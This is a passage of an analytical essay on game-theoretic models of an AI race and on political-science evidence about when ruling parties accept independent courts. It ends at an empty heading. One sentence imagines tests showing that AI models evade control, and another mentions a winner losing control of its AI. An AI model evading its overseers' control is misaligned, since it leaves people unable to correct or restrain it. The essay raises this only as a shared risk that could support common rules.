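*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly describes a race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers restraint as long as the other shows restraint too. Its example assigns payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for a race. A state that races alone should get 2 and the state it leaves behind 0, although the printed table appears to swap these two numbers. With the corrected payoffs, a state should hold back whenever it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will, so even quite poor verification could be good enough.

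But if racing alone were worth 12, the same game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state races whatever the other does. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a lone winner would be better off than a partner in mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman think it would not, because a race could start a war, the winner could lose control of its AI, and even a controlled superintelligence could destroy the winner's own democracy.

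In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI and can change speed at any time in response to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

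When this risk is low, matching the pace of safety research is not stable, and the firms race. When it is high, always racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, but a pacing strategy is. In between, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one example in this middle range, a firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will keep racing afterwards, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing is worth 0.3448, so it races. If the rival will slow down too, the leader does better by slowing down.

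Tan's result and Fudenberg and Koh's differ mainly because of what the rival does when a contender slows down. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model the firms can watch each other and threaten to resume racing. That threat is weaker if firms can hide new AI models for a while before deploying them, and pacing in the middle range then survives only if the delay is short enough. Pacing also depends on the starting point, since a leader that is already far ahead of safety research keeps racing.

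### When the laggard is the one that refuses

The leader's position matters more in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). In its model, two states each choose once whether to pause for maximum safety or to race. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1. In the most competitive version, losing the race is worth 0 and a catastrophe inflicts a loss of C on each state.

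The paper gives formulas for the values of C, the ratio of how bad a catastrophe is to how good a safe win is, at which each state would pause. For two evenly matched states with little uncertainty about the technology, a mutual pause becomes stable once C reaches about 1.6. Between that value and about 8.9, each state pauses only if it expects the other to pause as well. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever it expects the other to do.

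When one state's lead would give it an 88% chance of winning if both paused, the same formulas imply that the leader will pause whatever its rival does once C passes about 1.4. The laggard won't pause, even alongside the leader, until C reaches about 3.6. Between these values, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

This reverses the bargaining models, where the leader holds out. The difference comes from what the agreement covers. A pause tends to preserve the existing order, which suits the leader and removes the laggard's best chance of overtaking. A promise to share the prize suits the laggard, and the likelier the leader is to win, the more it expects to give up. If the leader wants restraint and the laggard wants protection, they can therefore trade a pause for a share of the prize.

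*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a trade of this kind. One state leads another in basic AI knowledge, and both hope to reach "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing.

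Under the deal, the laggard gains technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes. The leader becomes certain to finish first and no longer has to worry about accidents in the laggard's laboratories. But both will sign only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. In one of the paper's examples, both sign when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake. At three or more, the leader is too confident of winning to give anything away. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

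A close race can lead to a lasting agreement when everyday advances in AI are fairly valuable and the breakthrough matters a great deal. The high stakes make the leader willing to make concessions in exchange for certainty while the laggard is still a threat. If everyday advances are worth little, a large gap between the two is enough to prevent a race, because a laggard with no hope of winning will accept a deal or give up. If everyday advances are worth too much, no deal is possible, whatever the gap.

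The leader could offer money instead of sharing knowledge, but the laggard would have reason to refuse regular payments. The leader would stop paying once the laggard had fallen too far behind to resume the race. If the leader made a single large payment, the laggard could take it and carry on racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that stops sharing.

However, the leader does not share its final discovery. Once it reaches transformative AI, neither side has any further moves, and the laggard suffers the penalty for losing in every later period. Stafford and Trager's deal secures restraint during the race but does not protect the loser afterwards.

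### How much cheating would improve the odds

Whether a signed agreement holds depends on how much a state could gain by breaking it in secret. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on tamper-resistant AI chips, reduce this to one condition. They value a working agreement at 1, and both losing the race and a catastrophe at 0. A state should comply as long as the following product is less than 1:

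value of winning × chance that the race avoids catastrophe × chance that the first cheater wins

In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe. The agreement is then stable unless a cheater's chance of winning exceeds 74%. If inspectors catch violations quickly, the other side can respond before falling far behind, and the cheater's chance of winning stays near 50%.

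The condition also separates the two motives for a deal. If the risk of catastrophe is zero and the value of winning stays at 1.5, the limit falls from 74% to 67%, so in this example most of the stability comes from the fear of losing rather than the shared danger. If winning is instead worth 2, as it would be for a contender with no risk aversion and an equal share under the agreement, the limit without any danger is exactly 50%. An evenly matched contender then gains nothing from complying unless there is a shared danger.

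Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a state with an 80% chance of winning might sign. But with the numbers in their main example, racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to that state, and signing only 1. It would sign only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, valued winning less, or got better terms from its rival, an option Aarne and Petrie also propose.

### Signing before anyone knows who gains most

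Economists who study environmental treaties have asked whether countries should sign before or after they learn how much each would benefit. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Na and Shin, 1998) found that countries cooperate more widely if they negotiate before they know. *Learning and International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008) concluded that the prospect of learning usually reduces the total gain from a treaty.

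An example with three countries shows why. Each can cut pollution, and cutting q units costs it q²/2. Every unit cut, whichever country makes it, is worth 0.5 to the first country, 1 to the second and 1.5 to the third. Countries in a treaty choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while any country outside chooses the cut that is best for itself.

If three countries must decide whether to join a treaty before they learn how much each stands to gain, all three join, even though they will know by the time they make the cuts. Each expects to gain 4.5 if all three join and 4.25 if it alone stays out. If they find out before deciding, the country with the least to gain refuses, because it would get nothing from a full treaty and about 2.6 by staying out. No treaty between two of the countries is stable either, so the total gain falls from 13.5 to 7.25.

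Among AI contenders, a leader that has just learned how far ahead it is most resembles the reluctant country. But the result reverses in at least two cases.

Payments between countries can make the full treaty stable. In the example, the three countries together need at least 12.75 to prefer the full treaty to leaving it, and the treaty produces 13.5, so the country that gains most can pay the one that gains least to join. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty: Does the "Veil of Uncertainty" Help?* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2012) proposed payments that reduce the harm from learning and can even make learning beneficial.

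It also matters what the countries learn. Suppose they all value a cut equally but do not know whether it is worth 0.5 or 1.5 to each of them. In the example, all three stay in the treaty whichever value they learn, and knowing the value lets them choose the right cuts, which raises each country's expected gain from 4.5 to about 5.6. This does not hold in every model. Kolstad (2007), in *Systematic Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that learning about a danger common to all could make a treaty either larger or smaller.

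For AI, this suggests that evidence about who is ahead should have different effects from evidence about how dangerous the technology is. A country that learns its models are a year ahead has a reason to refuse equal terms. If tests show that everyone's models evade control, each country learns more about a danger it shares, which could strengthen the case for common rules without changing who expects to win.

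### Why a winner would keep its promises

In all these models of treaties and races, the hardest thing to explain is why the winner would keep a promise after winning. A repeated game shows what each of Stephenson's conditions (competition, moderation, patience and risk aversion) contributes.

In each round, the party in power decides how to divide one unit of resources between itself and a rival. Each party's utility is the square root of the resources it receives, and each values the next round at 90% of the present one. They have agreed to split the resources equally. If the party in power ever takes everything, whoever is in power takes everything in all later rounds. The table shows what the party in power gains by keeping or breaking the agreement, at different probabilities that power will change hands before the next round.

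| Chance that power changes hands | Value of keeping the agreement | Value of breaking it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.1 | 5.5 | Keep |
| 20% | 7.1 | 6.1 | Keep |
| 10% | 7.1 | 6.8 | Keep |
| 5% | 7.1 | 7.6 | Break |
| 0% | 7.1 | 10.0 | Break |

The party in power stops complying when its rival's chance of returning to power falls below about 8%, because retaliation is then too unlikely to matter. The agreement itself hasn't changed, and the rival may have kept every promise.

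Less patient parties stop complying sooner. If they value the next round at 80% of the present one, the agreement breaks down when the chance falls below about 18%. Agreements with moderate terms last longer. If the party in power has to give up only a fifth of the resources instead of half, it complies until the chance falls to about 3%. If the party in power were not risk-averse, it would always do better by taking everything.

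Dixit, Grossman and Gul (2000), in *The Dynamics of Political Compromise*, studied a more complex game of this kind, in which the parties' political strength changes over time. In the best agreements the parties can sustain, a party's share may depend on how the parties have recently shared power as well as on its present strength. Such an agreement can hold in cases where one with fixed shares would fail. In the example above, a party with a 5% chance of losing power would reject an equal split but would still keep a promise to hand over a fifth.

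In *Power Fluctuations and Political Economy*, Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2011) reached a similar conclusion about an economy in which the group in power allocates resources. They found that efficient compromises are easier to sustain when power changes hands more often. This goes against the common idea that a secure ruling group will govern better because it can plan ahead. A secure group may be patient, but it has less to fear from another group taking power.

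### Victory without a rematch

Unlike the winner of an election, a contender with a decisive strategic advantage in AI may never face another contest. If so, it is in the bottom row of the table, where the chance of losing power is zero. Even a winner that had promised others only 1% of the resources would then do better by breaking its promise.

The expectation of a permanent victory can also undermine an agreement long before anyone wins. If each round of the repeated game carries a 10% chance that the party in power will secure its position permanently, that party acts as if it were less patient, because retaliation matters only if the contest continues. The equal split then breaks down when the ordinary chance of losing power falls below about 17%, instead of 8%. If the chance of permanent victory exceeds about 35% per round, the split fails even when the party in power would otherwise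 have a 50% chance of losing it.

Two perfectly matched AI contenders could therefore both want an agreement as insurance against losing, since neither knows who will win. But if both expect the race to end soon, they could still be unable to rely on each other's promises, because it is the prospect of further competition that gives them a reason to keep the agreement.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain restraint partly because the contest never ends. No firm wins outright, and the one that falls behind can always catch up if the leader slows down. The results may apply better to companies competing for customers than to states trying to dominate each other, though Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the US and China.

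However, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that it isn't obvious that the winner of an AI race would gain a decisive strategic advantage over the losers. If this is right, the winner could still lose power later, and even a small chance of that can be enough for it to keep a small promise. In the repeated game, a winner would keep handing over 1% of the resources as long as its chance of losing power in each round was at least about 0.6%.

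## Statistical studies of political competition and independent courts

If a party in power restrains itself because it may lose power later, courts should be stronger where political contests are close than where one party dominates. To test this, some researchers have studied when countries write a court into their constitution, and others have studied when governments obey the courts they have. The results can differ because a government that plans to ignore a court gives up little by creating one.

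### Writing a court into the constitution

Ginsburg tested insurance theory on eighteen post-communist countries that set up constitutional courts after 1989. The test measures party strength as the gap between the seat shares of the largest and second-largest party or bloc in parliament, which ranges from 0.03 in Belarus to 0.59 in Romania. Ginsburg preferred this gap to the number of parties because the outcome is uncertain when two parties are equally large, even though there are only two.

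A party that expects to lose should want a court that will notice when the government violates the constitution. Ginsburg looked at three features that ought to help. Larger courts should make fewer mistakes, judges with long terms are harder to pressure, and open access lets citizens or lower courts raise cases that the government would rather avoid. Ginsburg regressed each feature separately on party strength, then did the same for an index that adds the three together.

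| Feature of the court | Coefficient on party strength | t-statistic | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | −0.10 as printed, −10.2 when recalculated | −2.30 | 95% |
| Length of term, in years | −3.05 | −1.22 | 75% |
| Open access | −0.71 | −1.03 | 70% |
| Combined index | −6.49 | −2.47 | 97% |

All four coefficients are negative, as insurance theory predicts, whereas pre-commitment theory predicts positive ones. Only the coefficients for court size and the index are significant at the usual 95% level, which with eighteen countries requires a t-statistic (the coefficient divided by its standard error) larger than about 2.1 in absolute value.

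The printed coefficient for court size would mean that even total dominance by one party removes only a tenth of a judge. Recalculating it from Ginsburg's country data gives −10.2, with the same constant and t-statistic. The printed figure is right only if party strength is measured in percentage points, but for the other coefficients it is measured as a fraction. A lead of 30 percentage points is therefore associated with about three fewer judges.

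With so few countries, a single one can change the results. In a new calculation from the same data, leaving out either the Czech Republic or Russia brings the t-statistic for court size to about −2.0, just short of significance at the 95% level. Leaving out Armenia, which combined a dominant party with life terms for judges, brings the t-statistic for term length to about −2.6, which is significant at that level. Party strength is also the only explanatory variable in each regression, so a country's population, wealth or legal tradition could account for some of the pattern. The number of judges is an odd measure of independence, because a government can also enlarge a court to fill it with allies.

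Another problem is that Ginsburg measured party strength by the first election after the constitution. He had a good reason, since most of these countries had previously been one-party states whose parliaments did not reflect the real range of opinion. But the drafters did not know the election result when they wrote the constitution. A party that feared defeat, secured a strong court and then won by a landslide would appear in the data as a dominant party that had accepted a strong court. The case would count against the theory, even though the party had behaved as the theory predicts.

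Ginsburg and Versteeg (2014), in *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, extended the test to 204 countries between 1781 and 2011. Their model compares each country with itself at other times, which controls for national characteristics that don't change, and it allows countries to influence each other. They found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drives the adoption of constitutional review, but no general evidence for explanations based on the spread of ideas, the needs of federal states or the diffusion of international norms.

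Kim and Nolette (2023), in *The Institutional Foundations of the Uneven Global Spread of Constitutional Courts*, disagree. Their data cover 172 countries from 1947 to 2019 and include 80 adoptions of a specialised constitutional court. They measured political competition by the same gap between the two largest parties. Countries with a smaller gap tended to adopt a court earlier, but the effect was not statistically significant. Legal tradition and outside advice mattered far more. In any given year, a common-law country was 83% less likely than a civil-law country to set up such a court. A country was about twenty times as likely to do so if the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutions, had been promoting the idea there through seminars, missions or opinions on draft laws.

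The two studies differ partly because they count different things. Ginsburg and Versteeg count constitutional review wherever a constitution's text provides for it, including review by ordinary courts. Kim and Nolette count only specialised courts, from the year they start work. They point out that the text-based data give South Korea a constitutional court from 1948, although the present one dates from 1988. In a supplement, they add that Ginsburg and Versteeg's comparison of each country with itself over time drops every country that never adopted review, which is a serious limitation in a study of why countries adopt it.

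Yet when Kim and Nolette also dated courts by the constitutional text, the effect of party strength became significant in the opposite direction to the one insurance theory predicts. In one version of their analysis, countries with a single party in the legislature adopted specialised courts at about five times the rate of countries with two equal parties.

Timing may explain some of this. Kim and Nolette match each adoption with party strength in the year before, and give one-party states the maximum score of 1. A country that ends one-party rule and writes a court into its new constitution within a year therefore counts as a case of a dominant party accepting a court, even if its politicians had no idea who would win the coming election. Kim and Nolette also control for recent transitions to democracy, which they find make adoption about four times as likely. According to insurance theory,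 parties should be especially unsure of their prospects just after a transition, so that estimate may include part of the effect of uncertainty.

The evidence on adoption is mixed, and much of the dispute is about whether a gap in seats reflects what politicians expected when they chose. Politicians who want a court's protection still have to settle on a design, and Kim and Nolette's results suggest that they choose one that their lawyers already understand or that outside experts recommend.

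### Obeying the court

Ginsburg and Versteeg write in *Models of Constitutional Review* that nearly three-quarters of the constitutions now in force provide for constitutional review, including many in non-democracies. Some courts with this power restrain nobody, so a better test of insurance theory is whether governments that may lose power allow courts more de facto independence.

Epperly and Zeng carried out such a test in the same study as their model of a leader who may face punishment after losing office, published in April 2025 in the *Journal of Law and Courts*. It covers 85 democracies between 1960 and 2006, with more than 2,200 observations, each of one country in one year. They measure how dangerous it is to lose office by the share of a country's earlier post-war leaders who ended up in prison, in exile or dead after leaving power. In 1970 this share was over 60% in Venezuela,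 12.5% in Costa Rica and zero in India. At least one former leader had met such a fate in 43% of the observations, and the average share in those was about a third.

Epperly and Zeng measure the chance of losing office with an index of how much of the legislature the opposition controls and how united it is. To measure the demand for insurance, they multiply this index by 1 plus the share of former leaders who were punished. They add the 1 because a country that has never punished a former leader might still do so. If the index is 0.4, the demand for insurance is 0.4 in a country that has punished no former leaders and 0.8 in a country that has punished all of them.

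Epperly and Zeng then compared each country with itself over time, controlling for national income and the number of years it had been democratic. Courts tended to be more independent when demand for insurance was higher, and chance alone would produce a relationship this strong less than once in a thousand times. They also report that the combined measure fits the data better than political competition alone.

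This is the strongest cross-national evidence for insurance theory, but it has at least two other possible explanations. Independent courts may help keep elections competitive, which would reverse the direction of cause and effect. And leaders who face a large, united opposition in the legislature may leave the courts alone because they cannot pass a law against the judges, rather than because they want insurance. The index cannot separate these two reasons, because it uses the opposition's current strength as a stand-in for its chance of winning later.

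To deal with reverse causation, Epperly and Zeng used instruments, which are outside influences on demand that should affect courts only by changing a leader's fear of losing office. Oil revenue and foreign aid help leaders stay in power by giving them money to spend without raising taxes. The punishment of former leaders in neighbouring countries may show a leader what to expect. One instrument multiplies the value of oil production by the neighbours' record of punishment (again plus 1), and a second uses foreign aid instead of oil.

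The estimated effect is large with both instruments. Raising demand from 0.37 to 0.57, a range that covers the middle half of the observations, raises judicial independence by one standard deviation. Raising demand from the lowest observed value to the highest moves a country from about the least independent courts found in any democracy to about the most independent.

These estimates deserve less trust than the simpler ones. Oil money should lower a leader's demand for insurance, while punishment in neighbouring countries should raise it, so a high value of their product is hard to interpret. Oil and aid might also affect courts directly, for example by funding patronage that reaches judges. Epperly and Zeng report a Sargan test, which checks whether several instruments are consistent with each other, and treat its result of p = 0.08 as evidence that theirs are sound. But a low p-value in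 this test is a warning sign, and 0.08 is only just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Both instruments also use the neighbours' record, so they could be consistent with each other and both still be wrong.

Besley, Persson and Reynal-Querol (2016), in *Resilient Leaders and Institutional Reform*, studied constraints on rulers more broadly, including those imposed by legislatures. They found that leaders with a secure hold on power were less likely to adopt strong constraints. This agrees with insurance theory and does not depend on how one measures the independence of courts. Again, it is hard to be sure which causes which, since a leader who faces few constraints can more easily become secure.

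### When a close contest makes courts less free

The political scientist Maria Popova argues that political competition weakens judicial independence in new and fragile democracies. *Political Competition as an Obstacle to Judicial Independence in Electoral Democracies* (2010) gives three reasons. A leader who may lose the next election gains more from obedient judges and cares about the outcome of more cases, while stiffer competition does not make pressuring the courts any harder or riskier. Popova's *Judges and Politicians* (2012) limits this "strategic pressure" theory to regimes that are neither consolidated democracies nor consolidated autocracies.

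The main evidence comes from lawsuits over who could stand for parliament in Ukraine in 2002 and Russia in 2003. The two countries had similar election laws, but Ukraine's election was more competitive. In *The Role of Ukrainian and Russian Courts*, another chapter of the 2012 book, Popova collected 134 disputes from 135 Ukrainian districts and 118 from 141 Russian ones. The analysis controlled for whether each candidate had a realistic chance of winning the seat and whether the district was closely fought.

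Among serious contenders, pro-government candidates in Ukraine had an 89% chance of winning in court, 27 percentage points more than opposition candidates, while those in Russia had an advantage of about 12 points. Among candidates with no realistic chance of a seat, the gaps were almost 25 points in Ukraine and about 5 in Russia. Stronger cases are unlikely to explain these gaps, because election monitors in both countries reported that pro-government candidates were the main users of state money, staff and buildings for campaigning, which was illegal. Impartial judges should therefore have ruled against them more often than against others.

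The evidence that Ukrainian courts were biased is fairly convincing, but the evidence that they were more biased than Russian courts is weaker. The advantage for pro-government candidates is statistically significant in Ukraine and not in Russia, but the Russian coefficient is still about two-thirds as large, and Popova does not test whether the two differ. The estimates are also very imprecise. For serious contenders in Russia, the 95% interval runs from 46% to 100% for pro-government candidates and from 34% to 96% for the opposition. The two countries and their elections can also differ in many ways besides how close the contest was.

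Still, the Ukrainian result shows that a court's design may reveal little about its practice. In Ginsburg's data, Ukraine has the largest constitutional court of the eighteen countries, open access to it, and a fairly small gap between the leading parties, so by those measures it is a good example of insurance. But the judges in Popova's study sat on ordinary courts, which politicians could pressure however the constitutional court was designed.

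Studies of more countries point the same way. Popova, in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence in Democracies*, found that competition is associated with a weaker rule of law in new democracies, and that this gradually reverses as a democracy matures. Aydın (2013), in *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes*, found that competition strengthens courts in advanced democracies and weakens them in developing ones. Epperly and Zeng's positive result does not rule this out. They adjust for the age of a democracy, but their main models estimate a single average effect for old and new democracies together, which can be positive even if the effect is negative in some countries.

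Popova and the insurance theorists both assume that leaders fear losing office, but they disagree about how leaders will respond. In insurance theory, courts protect a leader after a defeat, while Popova argues that they can help the leader avoid defeat.

In the earlier example of Epperly and Zeng's model, an independent court makes punishment less likely but slightly lowers every payoff. Suppose, with the same figures, that the leader has a 50% chance of losing office and that half of ousted leaders would be punished without such a court. By a new calculation, the court then raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.625 to 0.67, so the leader should want it. But if obedient judges could cut the chance of losing office to 40%, keeping control of them would raise the expected payoff to 0.70. The leader should prefer obedient judges whenever they cut that chance by more than six percentage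 points.

A leader with only a 4% chance of losing has much less use for obedient judges, because even perfectly obedient ones could raise the leader's chance of winning by only four points. This fits Popova's claim that secure Russian leaders left judges more room than insecure Ukrainian ones did. The same reasoning may explain why mature democracies differ. If voters or rival institutions would punish a leader caught pressuring judges, the attempt might lose more votes than it gained.

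Ginsburg wrote in 2002 that autocrats have no need for judicial review. But Epperly (2012), in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence in Non-Democracies*, argues that competition, where it exists, should matter even more outside democracies because losing office there is far more dangerous. *The Case for Independent Courts* (2024) also argues that an autocrat may want independent judges as protection after leaving power. However, this danger also gives autocrats more reason to stay in power by any available means. If they can use judges to shut out challengers, it could lead them to tighten their control.

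### Whether the insurance pays out

Politicians have no reason to support independent courts as insurance against losing power if those courts cannot protect them afterwards. *The Provision of Insurance?* (Epperly 2013) tested whether such courts do protect former leaders, using data on what happened to leaders who left office between 1960 and 2004. Leaders were significantly more likely to escape punishment in countries with more independent courts. The pattern held in old and new democracies and at different levels of economic development.

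One plausible reason is that judges who obey one government will usually obey the next. Loyal judges protect a leader in office, but once that leader loses an election, they have reason to please the new government. Independent judges are therefore less useful than loyal ones to a leader in power, but more useful after the leader leaves office.

The pattern does not prove that the courts protected former leaders. A habit of restraint among politicians may explain both the independent courts and the leaders' safety. The measure also counts any punishment of a former leader as a failure of the insurance, but a fair court might well imprison a corrupt former president.

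Epperly and Zeng also limit the claim to leaders who lose elections. They say the law gives little protection against attacks from outside the law, such as a coup. Independent judges can throw out a false corruption charge, but they cannot stop soldiers who ignore them.

### Applying the results to AI contenders

These studies give some support to a claim that also matters for AI, that secure leaders seem less willing to accept constraints than leaders who may lose power, at least in established democracies. But they provide little evidence about how quickly the motive fades as leaders become more secure. In the bargaining models, a leader's interest in a deal falls slowly at first and collapses only when victory is almost certain, whereas the main regressions of Ginsburg and of Epperly and Zeng fit a straight line, which assumes that each step towards dominance has the same effect.

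Only Armenia and Romania had a leading party more than 40 points ahead in Ginsburg's data, so the data provide little evidence about parties with very large leads. Even a large gap in seats after an election does not show whether the leading party had put its chances at 70% or 99% beforehand. A study of AI contenders would have to measure what each one believed about the race when it accepted or rejected a deal, and governments and companies have reasons to hide those beliefs.

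The data also exclude the kind of victory that matters most, one that later elections can't reverse. Epperly and Zeng study only democracies, so a country drops out of the sample if its ruling party abolishes real elections. A contender with a decisive strategic advantage might resemble the excluded countries, and correlations among the remaining ones can't show whether it would keep its promises.

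Political parties also do not have to create a binding institution from nothing, because they already share a police force, a civil service and a public that can punish them for defying a judge. Companies within one country share these things too, so the statistics probably apply better to OpenAI and Anthropic than to the United States and China. However, companies do not write the constitution. They can support or oppose a law and change their own boards, but the government decides which limits the courts will enforce on all of them.

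The studies cover a narrow range of danger compared with what AI contenders may fear. In Epperly and Zeng's measure, the worst possible record of punishment only doubles the demand for insurance, whereas a state in the AI race might fear losing its independence. If Popova is right, a danger that great would make the state want constraints more, but also try much harder to win.

Popova's results also bear on what powers a binding institution should have. Obedient judges were valuable in Ukraine because they could remove candidates from the ballot. Each side would likewise have a strong reason to influence the inspectors of a treaty body that could stop one side's AI project during the race. A body that could act only after the race, for example by ruling on how the winner must treat the loser, would be less useful to either side during it, but its rulings would be harder to enforce.

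## Constitutions in which one party gained or lost its lead

The histories of individual countries sometimes show what politicians feared when they created a court and how they treated it once they felt safe, something statistical studies cannot do.

### Ruling parties that saw defeat coming

Charles de Gaulle's constitution of 1958 gave France a Constitutional Council with narrow powers, intended mainly to stop parliament from encroaching on the executive. Only the president, the prime minister and the presidents of the two houses of parliament could ask it to examine a law. In 1971 the Council expanded its powers by striking down a law that violated freedom of association, a right that the constitution protects only through its preamble. This did little for the opposition, which still could not bring a case.

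Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, of the centre-right, narrowly won the French presidency in May 1974 and could see that the left might win the next parliamentary election. That October, a constitutional amendment allowed any 60 members of either house to refer a new law to the Constitutional Council. The legal scholar Michel Troper, in a chapter of *The Political Origins of Constitutional Courts* (Pasquino and Billi, 2009), treats this as a clear case of insurance. Giscard could not ask for a presidential veto because the king's use of the veto in 1792 had discredited the idea. If Giscard had mainly wanted to protect rights, it would have made more sense to allow challenges to laws already in force and to put trained lawyers on the Council.

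The left won in 1981 and nationalised large companies. The right took the nationalisation law to the Council, which accepted the nationalisations but made the government compensate shareholders better. When the right returned to power in 1986 and began to privatise, the left used the same procedure. Insurance may explain why Giscard offered this protection, but it doesn't explain why the Socialists and Communists voted against the amendment in 1974, since they were then the minority and the first to gain from it.

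The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which had governed Mexico since 1929, rebuilt the Supreme Court in December 1994. Its candidate, Ernesto Zedillo, had just won the presidency by more than 20 percentage points, but the party had begun to lose state governorships. The reform replaced the sitting justices with a court of eleven, required two-thirds of the Senate to confirm each one, and let a third of the members of either house challenge a new law. The PRI lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency in 2000.

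The PRI accepted these limits while it was still comfortably ahead. This agrees with the bargaining models, in which a leader keeps a strong interest in a deal until victory is almost certain. But the party was careful to limit what it gave up. It held about three-quarters of the Senate, enough to confirm the first justices alone, and the court needed eight of its eleven votes to strike down a law. Insurance may not have been the only motive. The PRI no longer had the two-thirds of the lower house needed to amend the constitution, so it may have accepted the limits partly to win the opposition's votes.

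### Taiwan, Korea and Mongolia

Ginsburg (2002), in *Constitutional Courts in New Democracies*, compared courts that took shape under very different balances of power.

| Country | Politics when the court took shape | Who chose the judges | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 1947 | One party, under Chiang Kai-shek | The president, with the approval of another branch | Renewable terms, no petitions from citizens |
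| Korea, 1987 | Three factions of similar strength | President, parliament and Supreme Court, three each | Citizens can petition the court |
| Mongolia, 1992 | A dominant former communist party | President, parliament and Supreme Court, three each | Citizens can petition, but parliament can reject first rulings |

Chiang was sure of becoming president and wanted the president to choose the judges. When Taiwan's justices tried to restrain the government in the 1950s, the legislature cut their jurisdiction. The justices then helped the ruling Kuomintang by suspending elections to the National Assembly, which let members elected on the Chinese mainland in the 1940s keep their seats for four decades. In 1990 the justices ordered these members to retire. Ginsburg thinks even this ruling did less to restrain power than to support a rising faction of the party against an older one. The justices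 grew bolder as democracy advanced, and constitutional amendments later made their terms non-renewable, so no president could threaten to withhold a second term.

In Korea, three factions negotiated the 1987 constitution behind closed doors, and none could count on winning the presidency. They limited each president to a single term and gave no branch control of the new constitutional court. The leaders of all three factions became president in turn. Judges had been much less secure under President Park Chung-hee, who ruled in the 1960s and 1970s and dismissed those who had voted to strike down a statute. The new court struck down a law in its first case, and in 2017 and 2025 it removed presidents whom parliament had impeached.

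Mongolia's court began well but soon entered a dispute with parliament that it lost. After the opposition's first election victory, in 1996, the court ruled that members of parliament could not serve as ministers. Parliament passed a law to allow it and then amended the constitution, and the court rejected both. In 2000 (Ginsburg's article gives 1998), the former communists won 72 of the 76 seats, enough to reject any of the court's first rulings. The court gave way in 2001. Korea's court had handled a similar dispute, over an acting prime minister, by ruling that individual legislators had no right to bring the case.

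The contrast between Korea and Taiwan fits insurance theory well, but Mongolia is harder to interpret. Ginsburg attributes Mongolia's shared appointments to uncertainty and attributes parliament's power to reject rulings to the strength of the leading party, but the same drafters chose both. If the theory can explain any mixture of features in this way, three countries are a weak test of it. A later chapter, *Rule by Law or Rule of Law?* (Ginsburg, 2009), groups Mongolia with Taiwan as places where the dominant party kept substantial influence over the court after democracy arrived.

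### Different losses need different protection

*The Forms and Limits of Constitutions as Political Insurance* (Dixon and Ginsburg, 2017) distinguishes three risks for politicians who lose office. They may lose political power, influence over policy, or even personal freedom if the new rulers want revenge. According to *Refining Political Insurance* (Dramanda, 2025), the earlier paper then describes two kinds of protection. One guards against rigged elections and politically motivated prosecutions, which protects both power and personal safety. The other lets former rulers challenge the new government's policies in court, for example on market regulation or religious law. The French amendment of 1974 mostly protected influence over policy, while Korea's single-term presidency protected the factions' access to power.

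Dramanda studies Indonesia, where the party that wanted insurance had just come to power. In 2001, a special session of the country's highest assembly removed President Abdurrahman Wahid after his coalition collapsed. His successor, Megawati Sukarnoputri, led the largest party, but it held only 154 of the 462 elected seats, so her opponents could have removed her in the same way. Her party proposed that a president should lose office only for breaking the law, and that a new constitutional court should judge the accusation. Dramanda concludes that insurance theory should cover anyone in an unpredictable transition, including those currently winning.

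The legal scholar Simon Butt had doubted that the theory fits Indonesia. He found that none of the court's rulings in 465 disputes over the 2004 elections benefited the politicians who had created the court. Dramanda replies that insurance requires an independent court, and that a court that favoured its founders would not be independent. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute from the court's rulings.

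Power insurance is probably the most valuable kind and the hardest to keep. A president who loses a court case about term limits has to leave office, which is a bigger loss than a single tax policy. In Bolivia, Evo Morales's party had only a simple majority in the assembly that wrote the new constitution and needed two-thirds, so the opposition could demand concessions. The 2009 constitution allowed a president one re-election and counted the term that Morales had begun in 2006 towards the limit. Verdugo (2017), in *How the Bolivian Constitutional Court Helped the Morales Regime …*, describes how the court then removed this limit. In 2013 it allowed Morales to run for a third term. Voters refused to lift the limit in 2016, but the following year the court set it aside on the grounds that it violated politicians' human rights.

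The opposition had voted for the constitution partly in return for this limit, and the court that should have enforced it gave Morales a legal way around it. Voters elected the judges, but only from candidates whom two-thirds of the legislature had approved, and after 2009 Morales's party held about two-thirds of the seats. Verdugo (2019), in *The fall of the Constitution's political insurance*, argues that such insurance is harder to put into effect and maintain than to agree on. In 2023, after the party had split between Morales and his successor, the court reversed its position and held that presidents could serve only two terms.

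Ginsburg suggests that when a party can rely on the courts as insurance, it may work less hard to win elections, much as an insured driver may take less care.

### When one party wins outright

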